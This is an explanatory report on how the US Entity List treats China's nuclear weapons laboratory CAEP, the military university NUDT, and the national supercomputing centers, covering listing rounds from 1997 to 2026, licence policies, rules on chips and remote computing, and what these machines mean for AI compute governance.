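# Chinese weapons and military supercomputing institutions on the US Entity List

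## The institutions, their computers and the US Entity List

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export specified US-controlled goods without a licence. Its Chinese entries include the laboratory that designs China's nuclear warheads, a military university and a military institute that build supercomputers, and most of the best-known public centres that house them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the list, added these organisations in several rounds starting in 1997, mainly because of the weapons work it believes they do or support.

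These computers also complicate AI policy. Training a large AI model takes many fast chips working together, so an international agreement to limit or monitor such training would probably begin with states telling each other what AI computing they have. Some of the computers states most want to hide, because they serve nuclear weapons programs or armed forces, are powerful enough that the agreement might have to count them. This problem applies to the United States as well as China. El Capitan, second in the June 2026 supercomputer ranking from TOP500 (2026), belongs to Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory of the US nuclear weapons agency. Its chips and speed are public, but what it computes about warheads is secret.

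### The institutions

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), listed in US rules as the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, is the central government's nuclear weapons laboratory. It dates from 1958 and has its main base at Mianyang, in the south-western province of Sichuan. Its Beijing branch, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, does the calculations for warhead design. In BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the US government described CAEP as the complex responsible for the research, development and testing of China's nuclear weapons. *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund*, translated by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, opens with much the same description. CAEP is mainly a user of supercomputers.

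The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) belongs to the People's Liberation Army and is based in Changsha, Hunan Province. It designs supercomputers, mainly the Tianhe series. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT used American processors and circuit boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which were located at the National Supercomputing Centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin.

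A second line of Chinese supercomputers, Sunway, is connected to the military through the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology (the Jiangnan Institute), west of Shanghai. The best-known Sunway machine, Sunway TaihuLight, led the world ranking in 2017. It also went to a public site, the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi.

The National Supercomputing Centers are state-backed institutions, each named after its city, that sell or grant computer time to many users, such as weather forecasters, drug researchers and aircraft designers. They overlap with universities and with each other. Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, directs both the Guangzhou and the Shenzhen centers, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). The Entity List gives the university's campus as the Guangzhou center's address.

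The published US case only partly supports the conclusion that China's nuclear weapons designers use supercomputers built by the army's engineers and housed in civilian centers. BIS named the builder, the machines and the cities. Its only statement about the use of Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 was that they "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It did not name CAEP or any other user, and it did not publish its evidence.

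### What an entry on the list does

BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

An Entity List entry places obligations on the seller. A company that wants to ship a server covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods and technology need an export licence, must check whether the buyer, anyone handling the server on the way, the recipient or the end user is on the list. If any of them is, the company checks that entry for which goods need a licence and how BIS will treat an application. The rules apply to covered goods wherever they are, so they bind a reseller in Singapore or Dubai as well as a manufacturer in California.

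For NUDT and the three centers added to the list with it in 2015, the licence requirement covered everything subject to the EAR. According to the guide at the head of BIS's *Entity List*, such an entry covers even ordinary goods that could otherwise go to the same country without a licence. The licence exceptions available to exporters in other cases do not apply either.

BIS's treatment of licence applications varies more by institution. In 2015 it said it would review applications involving NUDT and the three centers case by case. The same policy applied to CAEP until 2020, when BIS changed it to a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal.

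A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations go on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change one. The members need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts they can state, that an organisation has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in the activity. This standard is well below proof. No court hears the case, and the organisation need not have broken any US rule, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The organisation also gets no warning, because BIS reasoned in 2015 that advance notice would give its targets time to stock up on American goods or set up new names and addresses. Once listed, an organisation can ask for removal, in writing and in English.

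The Entity List is narrower than "blacklist" or "sanction", the terms people often use for it, suggest. It does not freeze assets; the Treasury keeps a separate list for that. American companies may still deal with a listed organisation, including buying from it, though BIS treats any such transaction as a warning sign. Banks may transfer its money unless the transfer serves an unlawful export. American researchers may work with a listed university on fundamental research that they are free to publish.

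The list also contains little information about hardware. NUDT's 2015 entry gave only a name and a street in Changsha, and did not mention its computers. Even the names can be unreliable. In the notice that listed NUDT, BIS removed a German company, SATCO GmbH of Bremen, after an unrelated firm with the same name asked for relief. BIS conceded that no company of that name legally existed in Bremen.

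Entity List restrictions also leave a gap for subsidiaries, because an entry covers an organisation's branches but not a legally separate company, unless BIS lists that company too or it acts as a front. BIS therefore had to name ten CAEP affiliates individually in 2020, including the Beijing Computational Science Research Center. A rule issued in September 2025 (BIS, 2025) automatically extended the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, cite an estimate that the rule reached 20,000 companies in China alone. Washington suspended the rule a few weeks later, after a trade truce with Beijing, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

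The US enforces the Entity List, but some listed organisations still report buying American chips, so a listing does not show that an organisation lacks them. By late June 2026, Koren and Spicher had counted seven US export enforcement actions that year, six of which arose from Entity List violations. At least six listed Chinese universities have reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to a CNN investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), and two with known military ties reported purchases within the last few months.

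Chinese companies can also rent chips in a foreign data center without importing anything. BIS addressed this in a separate rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data center that provides companies headquartered in China with computing above a set threshold. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

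### Simulation, AI and the number formats

Whether a weapons laboratory's computer matters for AI depends first on the kind of arithmetic it does fast. The FP64 format stores each number in 64 binary digits, or bits, enough for about 16 significant decimal digits. FP16 uses 16 bits, enough for about three. For example, adding 1 to 2,048 in FP16 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049.

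A physics simulation works out the state of a material at one instant, uses the result to work out the next, and repeats this for perhaps millions of steps, so small errors can build up until the answer is worthless. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra (2026), describes a turbulence simulation of 1.5 million steps whose programmers stored numbers in 32 bits to save space but kept the critical arithmetic in the more precise FP64.

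AI training is less sensitive to rounding. It adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, by small amounts, each estimated from a sample of the data. These estimates are already noisy, so some rounding does little harm, though programmers usually keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits to avoid the 2,048 problem. Shorter numbers take up less memory and let the same chip do many more operations a second, so AI developers mostly train in FP16, a similar format or an even shorter one.

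Supercomputers now reach speeds measured in exaflop/s (1 exaflop/s is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second). An exaflop/s figure means very little unless the reader knows which number format the calculations used.

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed in FP64 arithmetic. Its test, High Performance Linpack, times a machine as it solves *n* simultaneous linear equations in *n* unknowns. This requires about two-thirds of *n* cubed operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the speed. LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that has led the ranking since June 2026, solved more than 37 million equations at 2.198 exaflop/s. The table of coefficients alone would fill about 11 petabytes, and the solution takes about four and a half hours at that speed.

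Linpack does not measure short-format arithmetic, so the ranking is a bad guide to AI capacity. Microsoft's Eagle ranks seventh with 0.561 exaflop/s, about a quarter of the score of LineShine, which ranks first. But Eagle's core count implies that it contains 14,400 H100 chips, whose combined FP16 peak is about 14 exaflop/s. Dongarra puts LineShine's FP16 peak at 11 exaflop/s. Eagle is therefore ahead on paper for AI work, though real training runs on any machine fall well short of peak.

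A companion test called HPL-MxP comes closer to AI training. It does most of the solving in lower-precision numbers and then corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy. LineShine scored 7.92 exaflop/s on it, which TOP500 ranked fourth. The test still measures equation-solving, so a good score does not prove that a machine can train a large model efficiently.

Supercomputers for simulation and clusters for AI used to be fairly distinct. They now overlap because both rely heavily on multiplying large tables of numbers, and chip designers have built circuits for this that accept several number formats. LineShine's processors handle FP64, FP32, FP16 and 8-bit whole numbers, and the machine's peak speed doubles from FP64 to FP32 and again from FP32 to FP16. Its software works with PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. El Capitan's AMD accelerators also handle both long and short formats.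 AI machines are less suited to simulation, since designers of some recent AI chips have given up nearly all FP64 speed to make room for short formats. But a state that buys a modern machine for weapons physics may well get a usable AI machine too, even if it didn't intend to.

### Declaring computers

Under a declaration regime, states report specified facilities or equipment to each other or to an international body, which can check the reports. One example from nuclear arms control is India's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. An annex to the agreement lists the reactors and fuel plants that the agency safeguards. The list grows as India adds facilities, and BIS noted that the agency had published its twelfth update by November 2025.

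India's annex lists only civilian facilities and leaves out its military nuclear sites. An agreement on AI computing that followed this pattern would not cover CAEP or NUDT. Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat a public center whose machine forecasts the weather for one customer and, if the US finding is right, supports nuclear weapons work for another.

No agreement requires states to declare their AI computing. The Entity List is no substitute, because it is one government's judgement of organisations in another country, and listed organisations have no duty to report anything. The TOP500 is the closest thing to a public register of the largest Chinese machines, but its entries are voluntary. LineShine appeared there because its owners chose to submit a result. In its November 2026 edition, TOP500 (2026) noted that it had no report of any other big system from China.

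## How the institutions were listed, 1997 to 2026

BIS listed these institutions in five rounds, in 1997, 2015, 2019, 2020 and 2021. Its published reasons shifted over that period from nuclear weapons to military computing in general, and became vaguer. The biggest changes since 2021 have come from rules that name no new supercomputing center but cover chips made outside the United States, companies owned by listed organisations, and computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

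### The committee and its legal grounds

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body that the Commerce Department chairs, decides which organisations go on the list. Removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep an organisation listed even when the others would remove it. The Energy Department's seat probably matters most for these institutions, because the department runs the American weapons laboratories and knows what warhead designers need from a computer.

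The regulations require "specific and articulable facts", meaning facts the committee could state if it had to. In its 2015 finding on NUDT, BIS instead wrote "articulated", which would mean facts somebody had stated, but the notice contains very few. BIS came closest to explaining why in its remarks on removing the German company SATCO. It said the committee relies partly on classified and law-enforcement information, and that BIS was "not at liberty" to give the public the details. Those remarks concern removals, but additions presumably draw on the same kind of material.

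Two sections of the EAR provide the legal grounds. Section 744.2 requires a licence when a seller knows that goods will be used in "nuclear explosive activities", which include research, design and testing as well as building a device. It applies whether or not the buyer is on any list. Section 744.11 lets the committee list organisations for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and its five paragraphs of examples are not exhaustive. Section 744.11 is much easier to use. BIS listed NUDT under it and cited 744.2 only to describe what it thought the Tianhe computers were for, so it did not have to show that any particular American part had gone into nuclear work.

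Each entry also sets a policy for reviewing licence applications. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the goods and their stated use, and may attach conditions. BIS noted in 2025 that exporters can always apply, even under a presumption of denial.

Exporters screen customers by comparing their names and addresses with the list, so an entry can include aliases and several street addresses. The regulation also allows BIS to list an address on its own, and in October 2025 BIS added three addresses along with 26 organisations.

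### The weapons laboratory, 1997

BIS added CAEP to the Entity List on 30 June 1997, less than five months after creating the list. BIS wrote in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that the list's original purpose was to address nuclear proliferation. Proliferation usually means the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, but China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and is one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Listing CAEP meant that American goods would need a licence before they could help an existing arsenal, and did not accuse CAEP of breaking a treaty.

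The CAEP entry has grown as BIS revised it in 2001, 2010, 2011 (twice), 2012 and June 2020. Most of its current aliases are names of CAEP institutes in and around Mianyang, which work in fields including explosives, fluid physics, special materials and machining. Two aliases name computing institutions, the Southwest Computing Center and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, so an exporter selling servers to either should recognize the connection to CAEP. The entry also contained errors. Until 2020, for example, it gave one Chengdu address a seven-digit postcode, although Chinese postcodes have six digits.

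For 23 years BIS reviewed applications to supply CAEP case by case. This was milder than the presumption of denial it applied in 2015 to a Peshawar car business, which it accused of supporting the Haqqani network, a militant group. BIS did not explain in its published rules why a nuclear weapons laboratory had the softer policy. It may have chosen case-by-case review so that it could approve harmless sales, at a time when Washington was less worried about Chinese technology than it later became.

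### NUDT and the Tianhe centers, 2015

The rule of 18 February 2015 was the first to connect supercomputing centers with nuclear weapons. BIS's two-sentence argument was that NUDT had built the Tianhe machines with American parts and that the machines were believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities.

BIS made a weaker case against the centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin than against NUDT. It attributed no action to the centers and cited only their connection with two named supercomputers, without specifying which center was connected with which machine. It also did not allege that NUDT had obtained its American parts illegally.

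The finding may be correct even though the US government published little evidence for it. A government would be very unlikely to publish intelligence about a weapons laboratory's computer use, because the details could reveal how it found out. But outsiders can conclude from the rule only that the US government believed the finding in 2015 and that four departments were involved in acting on it. They cannot judge how good the evidence was, or whether the nuclear work took up most of a machine's time or a few hours a month.

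The licence requirement covered even replacement circuit boards, so NUDT now depended on US officials for upgrades unless it changed suppliers. Officials reviewed applications case by case and could still approve them. BIS published no response from the institutions.

### Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and new names for NUDT, 2019

By June 2019 American concern had widened to China's development of exascale computers, machines capable of at least 1 exaflop/s in FP64. The central claim in BIS's rule of 24 June was that NUDT, the Jiangnan Institute and Sugon led this development. Sugon, a company that makes servers and supercomputers, grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

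BIS said it listed Sugon because the company had publicly acknowledged "a variety of military end uses and end users" of its computers. This is the easiest claim to check in the five listing rules because it refers to the company's own public statements, though BIS did not cite them. BIS said it listed the Jiangnan Institute because it belonged to the 56th Research Institute of the army's General Staff and its mission was to support military modernisation. China had dissolved the General Staff Department in a reorganisation in early 2016, so BIS's description of the owner was out of date, even if the institute was still connected to the military.

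The new allegation against NUDT was that it had evaded the controls. According to BIS, the university had since 2015 bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not in its entry. The disguise was slight, since *guofang keji* is Chinese for "national defence technology" and all four addresses are in the same district of Changsha as the original one. If it worked, it was because software that checks names against a list in English will not match a half-translated one. BIS misspelled the alias as "Hunan Guofang Kei University" in part of its notice.

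BIS added the alias and the addresses, and it also changed NUDT's licence policy from the case-by-case review listed in 2015 to a presumption of denial. This larger change appears in the table at the end of the rule but not in BIS's written summary. From then on, NUDT faced a stricter policy than the one set in 2015 for the centers that housed its computers.

BIS also changed its account of the 2015 finding, and offered no evidence for either version. The original referred to "nuclear explosive activities". In 2019 BIS wrote that the Tianhe machines were "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". Nuclear explosive simulation is narrower than the original wording and a more plausible description of what a computer does. Military simulation was a new claim, and could cover anything from aircraft design to war games.

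The rule also listed Higon, a chip and computer company, and two Chengdu companies that designed or produced processors, because of their ownership. Sugon was the majority owner of Higon, which held stakes in the other two. BIS found a "significant risk" that the three would act contrary to US interests, which is enough for listing under section 744.11. It did not claim that they had already done so.

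### CAEP's affiliates, 2020

A year later, in a rule of 5 June 2020, BIS listed ten organisations that CAEP owned or operated, or that were directly affiliated with it. The only ground it gave was that all ten had procured American goods for activities contrary to US interests, and it did not name the goods.

Some of the ten are trading companies, such as China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation, whose names suggest a purchasing role. Others are research centers that have ordinary dealings with foreign scientists, including the Beijing Computational Science Research Center and the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research. The addresses provide some evidence of affiliation that BIS did not state. BIS added 64 Mianshan Road, Mianyang, to CAEP's own entry, and the same street address appears in the entries for four of the ten affiliates. China Jiuyuan also shares two Beijing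 addresses with CAEP. This evidence supports the claim that the companies were close to the laboratory, but it does not show what they bought or for whom.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to all ten and moved CAEP itself to the same policy. After the change, a supplier of scientific software or computers could no longer expect a licence to sell to the laboratory, or sell to a legally separate affiliate without one.

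### Four more centers and three chip designers, 2021

In a rule that took effect on 8 April 2021, BIS added the National Supercomputing Centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, bringing the number of listed centers to seven. It also added three processor designers: the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, Sunway Microelectronics and Tianjin Phytium Information Technology.

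BIS listed all seven for the same reason. It found that they were involved in activities supporting China's "military actors", its "destabilizing military modernization efforts" and/or its programs for weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", BIS did not have to decide which institution supported which of these, so the rule does not establish that the Shenzhen center, for example, has ever done nuclear work. BIS named two computers in the 2015 rule, but in the 2021 rule it named none and cited no purchase, customer or project.

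BIS recorded names more carefully. The Shenzhen center's entry includes the alias "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", and Jinan's includes "Shandong Computing Center", either of which might pass as an ordinary commercial buyer. One of the Zhengzhou center's three addresses is a room in Zhengzhou University's Institute of Drug Research. The center may only have had an office there, but the address shows how close a listed center can be to civilian science.

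The next day, Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese technology companies and protect its own dominance. He said such pressure would not stop China's technical progress and promised necessary measures to defend Chinese companies.

In the 2019 rule, BIS made leadership in exascale computing part of its case, though such leadership is an achievement as well as a possible threat. This gives some support to the objection that the United States wanted to slow China's technology. But a government can have that motive and still be right about who uses the technology. The objection does not explain Sugon's acknowledged military customers. It also does not settle whether the four centers have military users, because neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a list of such users or evidence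 that there are none.

BIS reviews license applications for all seven entries under a presumption of denial. Listing the chip designers was arguably more damaging than listing the supercomputing centers. A center can buy a different machine, but a designer that loses access to American design software and to factories using American equipment may have no replacement of the same quality. The 2021 listing did not by itself cover every chip made abroad, and BIS addressed that gap in 2022.

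### Supercomputer parts and foreign-made chips, 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule BIS published on 13 October 2022, applied to China as a whole. It placed new controls on advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, added a control on goods for supercomputers, and altered the Entity List. BIS justified these changes partly by China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian and military bodies to share technology.

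Under the supercomputer control, a seller needs a licence for certain chips and computer parts if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China, whoever the buyer is. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 petaflop/s in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. The volume limit is meant to separate a single, densely packed machine from computers spread around a building. LineShine's TOP500 score is about 22 times the FP64 threshold.

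This added little to the requirements on American goods for centers already on the list, since those goods needed a licence anyway. It made more difference to unlisted centers and to intermediaries. An unlisted contractor could no longer buy parts freely if the seller knew where they were going.

Foreign-made chips were the larger gap. Processors designed in China often came from factories in Taiwan, and US rules generally did not cover finished chips with little American content. BIS closed the gap with a foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad is subject to the EAR under such a rule if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Most advanced chip factories use such equipment.

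Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) lists the Entity List changes among these product rules. BIS added a "footnote 4" to 28 existing Chinese entries, including NUDT, the Jiangnan Institute, Sugon and all seven supercomputing centers. The footnote extends the licence requirement for these organisations to foreign-made items that the rule covers. As a result, NUDT could no longer count on having processors it designed made in Taiwan without American permission.

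BIS has since used the footnote against AI developers. In March 2025 it attached the footnote to a new entry for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, saying the academy had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BIS had listed NUDT in 2015 over a computer's suspected part in weapons physics, whereas under the 2025 entry building an AI model could itself lead to a listing.

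In January 2026, BIS partly relaxed its policy, moving some advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change does not directly benefit the listed institutions. The Federal Register text requires sales to comply with the controls on particular users and uses, and buyers to screen their own customers so that prohibited organisations cannot use the chips remotely. This screening depends on Chinese buyers being willing to turn away customers such as a military university, and on someone outside China being able to tell whether they have.

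### Companies that listed organisations own, 2025

BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, covering companies at least half owned by listed organisations, to try to avoid having to list subsidiaries one at a time. A listed organisation could set up a new company whenever BIS noticed the last one, and BIS complained that adding more listings in response used up staff time and never kept pace with the new companies.

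The new rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed organisation held 30 percent of a company and another held 25 percent, the company would also be restricted, and BIS would apply the strictest of its owners' licence terms. If listed owners hold less than half, a significant minority stake or a shared board member is only a warning sign that calls for more checking. A seller that does not know who owns a customer must find out, use a licence exception, or apply for a licence. Liability is strict, so a seller that acted in good faith can still be liable.

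The rule would have made some earlier entries unnecessary, such as Higon's in 2019, because Sugon held a majority stake in it. It would work less well for CAEP's ten affiliates, because BIS described them as owned by the laboratory, operated by it or directly affiliated with it, and only ownership counts towards the 50 percent. A research center that CAEP runs but does not own would still need its own entry, as would a new supercomputing center founded by a city government.

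BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after the trade truce, and estimated that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications during the one-year pause. That is few compared with the estimated 20,000 affected companies in China. Perhaps most of them buy little that the EAR covers, or perhaps BIS expected sellers to give up on such customers without applying. The BIS notice extending the suspension to 10 January 2027 does not explain the new date. The restrictions return after that date unless BIS acts again. Until then, BIS has to keep naming subsidiaries one by one, although other controls on chips and military uses may still apply to them.

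### Renting computing abroad, 2026

All the earlier rules concerned goods that are shipped or handed over, so they did not cover rented computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export.

BIS had already limited who may own such chips abroad. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, it reminded exporters that advanced chips for an organisation headquartered in China need a licence even if the organisation's office is outside China. That requirement dates from November 2023. It covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore, but did not stop a foreign data centre owner from renting capacity to the same company.

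The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns data centers that rent computing to Chinese customers. The announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Under the new section 744.24, the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the data center's Chinese customers. The threshold for the computing they rent is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit (FP16) operations a second, which gives roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

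The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that operate as one. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. On that reading, two unconnected data centers could each supply a Chinese customer with just under the limit. The control still applies after the chips are sold, so an operator that starts with European customers needs a licence if it later takes on large Chinese ones. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

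BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but its description of the new section covers any "entity" headquartered in China, which seems to include laboratories and universities. The section applies equally to listed and unlisted centers because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. BIS will review license applications case by case, a milder policy than most of these institutions face for goods.

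The rule probably affects the listed institutions' AI work more than their weapons work. CAEP seems unlikely to run warhead codes on a rented machine in another country, where the operator could watch, but an institution that cannot import enough chips has a reason to rent them to train models on unclassified data. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. This makes smuggling chips to listed buyers harder. The rule does not cover chips already in China, including those that some listed universities have reported buying.

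### Listed and unlisted centers

The table gives the ground that BIS published in each round, shortened, and the licence policy it set.

| Institution | Date of listing | Published ground | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAEP | 30 June 1997 | Nuclear proliferation concerns; in 2020 BIS described it as responsible for China's nuclear weapons | Case by case; presumption of denial since June 2020 |
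| NUDT | 18 February 2015 | Used American parts to build Tianhe machines believed to serve nuclear explosive activities | Case by case; presumption of denial since June 2019 |
| Centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | 18 February 2015 | Location of those machines | Case by case when listed |
| Jiangnan Institute | 24 June 2019 | Army ownership; supports military modernisation | Presumption of denial |
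| Sugon | 24 June 2019 | Acknowledged military users | Presumption of denial |
| Higon and two Chengdu chip companies | 24 June 2019 | Risk arising from Sugon's and Higon's ownership stakes | Presumption of denial |
| Ten CAEP affiliates | 5 June 2020 | Bought American goods for activities contrary to US interests | Presumption of denial |
| Centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | 8 April 2021 | Support for military actors, military modernisation and/or weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |
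| Three chip designers, including Phytium | 8 April 2021 | Same as the four centers above | Presumption of denial |
| Centers in Chengdu, Xi'an and Kunshan | Not named in the 2015 or 2021 rules | None in those rules | None set in those rules |

The two rules that listed supercomputing centers did not include those in Chengdu, Xi'an and Kunshan. BIS publishes its reasons for adding an organisation but not for leaving one out, so their absence does not mean BIS found that they do no military work. BIS also amends the regulations often. eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy* (2026) records a change to the volume containing the list as recently as 8 July 2026. An exporter therefore has to check the current entries, including the aliases, before each shipment.

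An unlisted supercomputing center has only slightly better access to advanced AI chips than a listed one, because the controls that began in 2022 apply to China generally and to supercomputers in particular. The unlisted center can benefit from the January 2026 relaxation if its purchase meets the other conditions. Listing makes a bigger difference for ordinary goods. A company can sell an unlisted center storage equipment, cooling pumps or office computers without the licence it would need to sell them to the listed center in Guangzhou.

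## China Academy of Engineering Physics: computing for nuclear weapons

China last announced a nuclear test in July 1996. Since then, CAEP has had to use calculations and laboratory experiments to judge whether its warheads still work, and the calculations need large computers. Open sources describe its simulation software fairly well but contain much less about the machines that run it. One published paper places a Tianhe computer at a CAEP research center in Beijing. This computer is not one of the two that BIS named in 2015, and the US claim about those two remains unconfirmed.

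### Institutes in Mianyang and Beijing

CAEP was called the Ninth Academy in the 1970s, according to the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2015). Some of its institutes still go by numbers, such as the 901 and 902 Institutes, which are listed as aliases in OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists. *Containment Breach* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on China, places CAEP under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. The committee adds that CAEP develops lasers, directed-energy weapons and conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, so a computer at CAEP does not necessarily serve the warhead program.

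CAEP's operations in Sichuan include the Southwest Computing Center and large experimental facilities. Outsiders can use some of CAEP's facilities through a fund that CAEP and the National Natural Science Foundation of China set up in 2000 to support basic research on national security. The fund's 2024 call for proposals, *2024年度NSAF联合基金项目指南*, offers access to a research reactor at Mianyang, a laser called Xingguang III and a terahertz free-electron laser. It also lists 32 research topics, with average funding of about 2.6 million yuan per project over four years. The topics are specific enough to give a good idea of the problems CAEP is working on, though presumably not the most secret ones.

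Much of the software work is done in Beijing, where in 2004 the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics began building a framework that handles the parallel programming in a simulation. A physicist writes the equations for one patch of space, and the framework divides the patches among many processors and passes data between neighbouring patches. *JASMIN*, the developers' journal article named after the framework, gives laser fusion as the reason for building it. Laser fusion uses intense light to compress and heat a small fuel capsule until atomic nuclei fuse. The physics overlaps with that of thermonuclear weapons, which is one reason weapons laboratories in several countries study it.

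The institute also takes part in open science. In 1999, two years after CAEP went on the Entity List, the institute co-sponsored a workshop on flow through porous materials with the US Army Research Office and the US Office of Naval Research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Fusion Energy Base's *Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM)* lists the institute's recent papers, including September 2026 work on the properties of hot, dense aluminium and on laser-driven positron beams.

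CAEP also has a software center for large simulations, headquartered in Beijing. Its list of jobs for new graduates, *2021届校园招聘岗位需求* (2020), advertised 14 kinds of research post, all requiring doctorates. About half were for general tools such as grid generation, equation solvers and graphics. The rest covered particular kinds of physics, including the transport of neutrons and photons, the flow of several materials at once, and the behavior of matter under explosive shock and radiation. One post was for software to assess damage to "large high-value targets" under extreme loads, and included looking after customers. The center seems to write programs for outside users, some of whom work on military problems.

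The Beijing Computational Science Research Center is probably the most open of the Beijing bodies. According to its English website, it works under CAEP's auspices and dates from August 2009. Its *Overview* lists 40 full-time research faculty, 72 postdoctoral fellows and 65 doctoral students, in fields that include green-energy materials, quantum optics and biology. The House committee notes that the center also acknowledges a role in defence research. CAEP's high-pressure research center, HPSTAR, is less open. Its official language is English, but the committee found no mention of CAEP on its English website.

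### Simulation after the last test

Two months after its final test, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it is not in force.

Warheads change in storage. The 2024 call includes topics on how a plastic-bonded explosive ages under heat and stress, how a uranium alloy deforms and how gases react in sealed spaces over years. The foundation does not mention warheads in these topics, but it is hard to think of another product that combines all three. A laboratory that cannot detonate a warhead to test it has to calculate whether such changes matter. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of CAEP's American counterparts, describes the same task in *High Performance Computing*, saying that its simulations predict the performance, safety and reliability of US weapons and help to certify that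 they would function.

Such a simulation divides an object into a very large number of small cells. At each time step, one part of the program calculates how the material moves (hydrodynamics). Another calculates how radiation and particles carry energy from cell to cell. A third supplies material properties, such as the pressure of a metal at a given density and temperature. The program has to keep these calculations in step because their results affect one another. Radiation heats a material, the heat raises its pressure, the pressure moves it, and the movement changes where the radiation can travel.

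The computation needed rises steeply with detail. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. In most hydrodynamics programs it also halves the longest safe time step, because nothing may cross a whole cell in one step. The work therefore grows 16-fold, and a run that took a day takes more than two weeks.

Particle transport can be even more demanding. The number of neutrons or photons depends on three coordinates of position, two of direction and one of energy, as well as on time. A program that divides each of the first six variables into 100 intervals must store a trillion values at every instant, or 8 terabytes in FP64. The alternative is the Monte Carlo method, which follows a random sample of particles. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so an answer ten times as accurate needs a hundred times as many particles.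 The software center was hiring for both methods in 2020.

A program can solve its equations correctly and still be wrong about the world, so laboratories compare its results with measurements. The U.S. Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) includes the reanalysis of old underground-test data in the history of the department's simulation program. Laboratory experiments supply further checks, but each covers only part of the problem. The 2024 call includes experiments on how strong shocks disturb the boundary between two fluids and how X-rays burn away light materials. Only a nuclear explosion tests everything together. China carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so CAEP has far fewer old results to check its programs against. As a result, CAEP probably relies more on simulation and has less reason to trust it.

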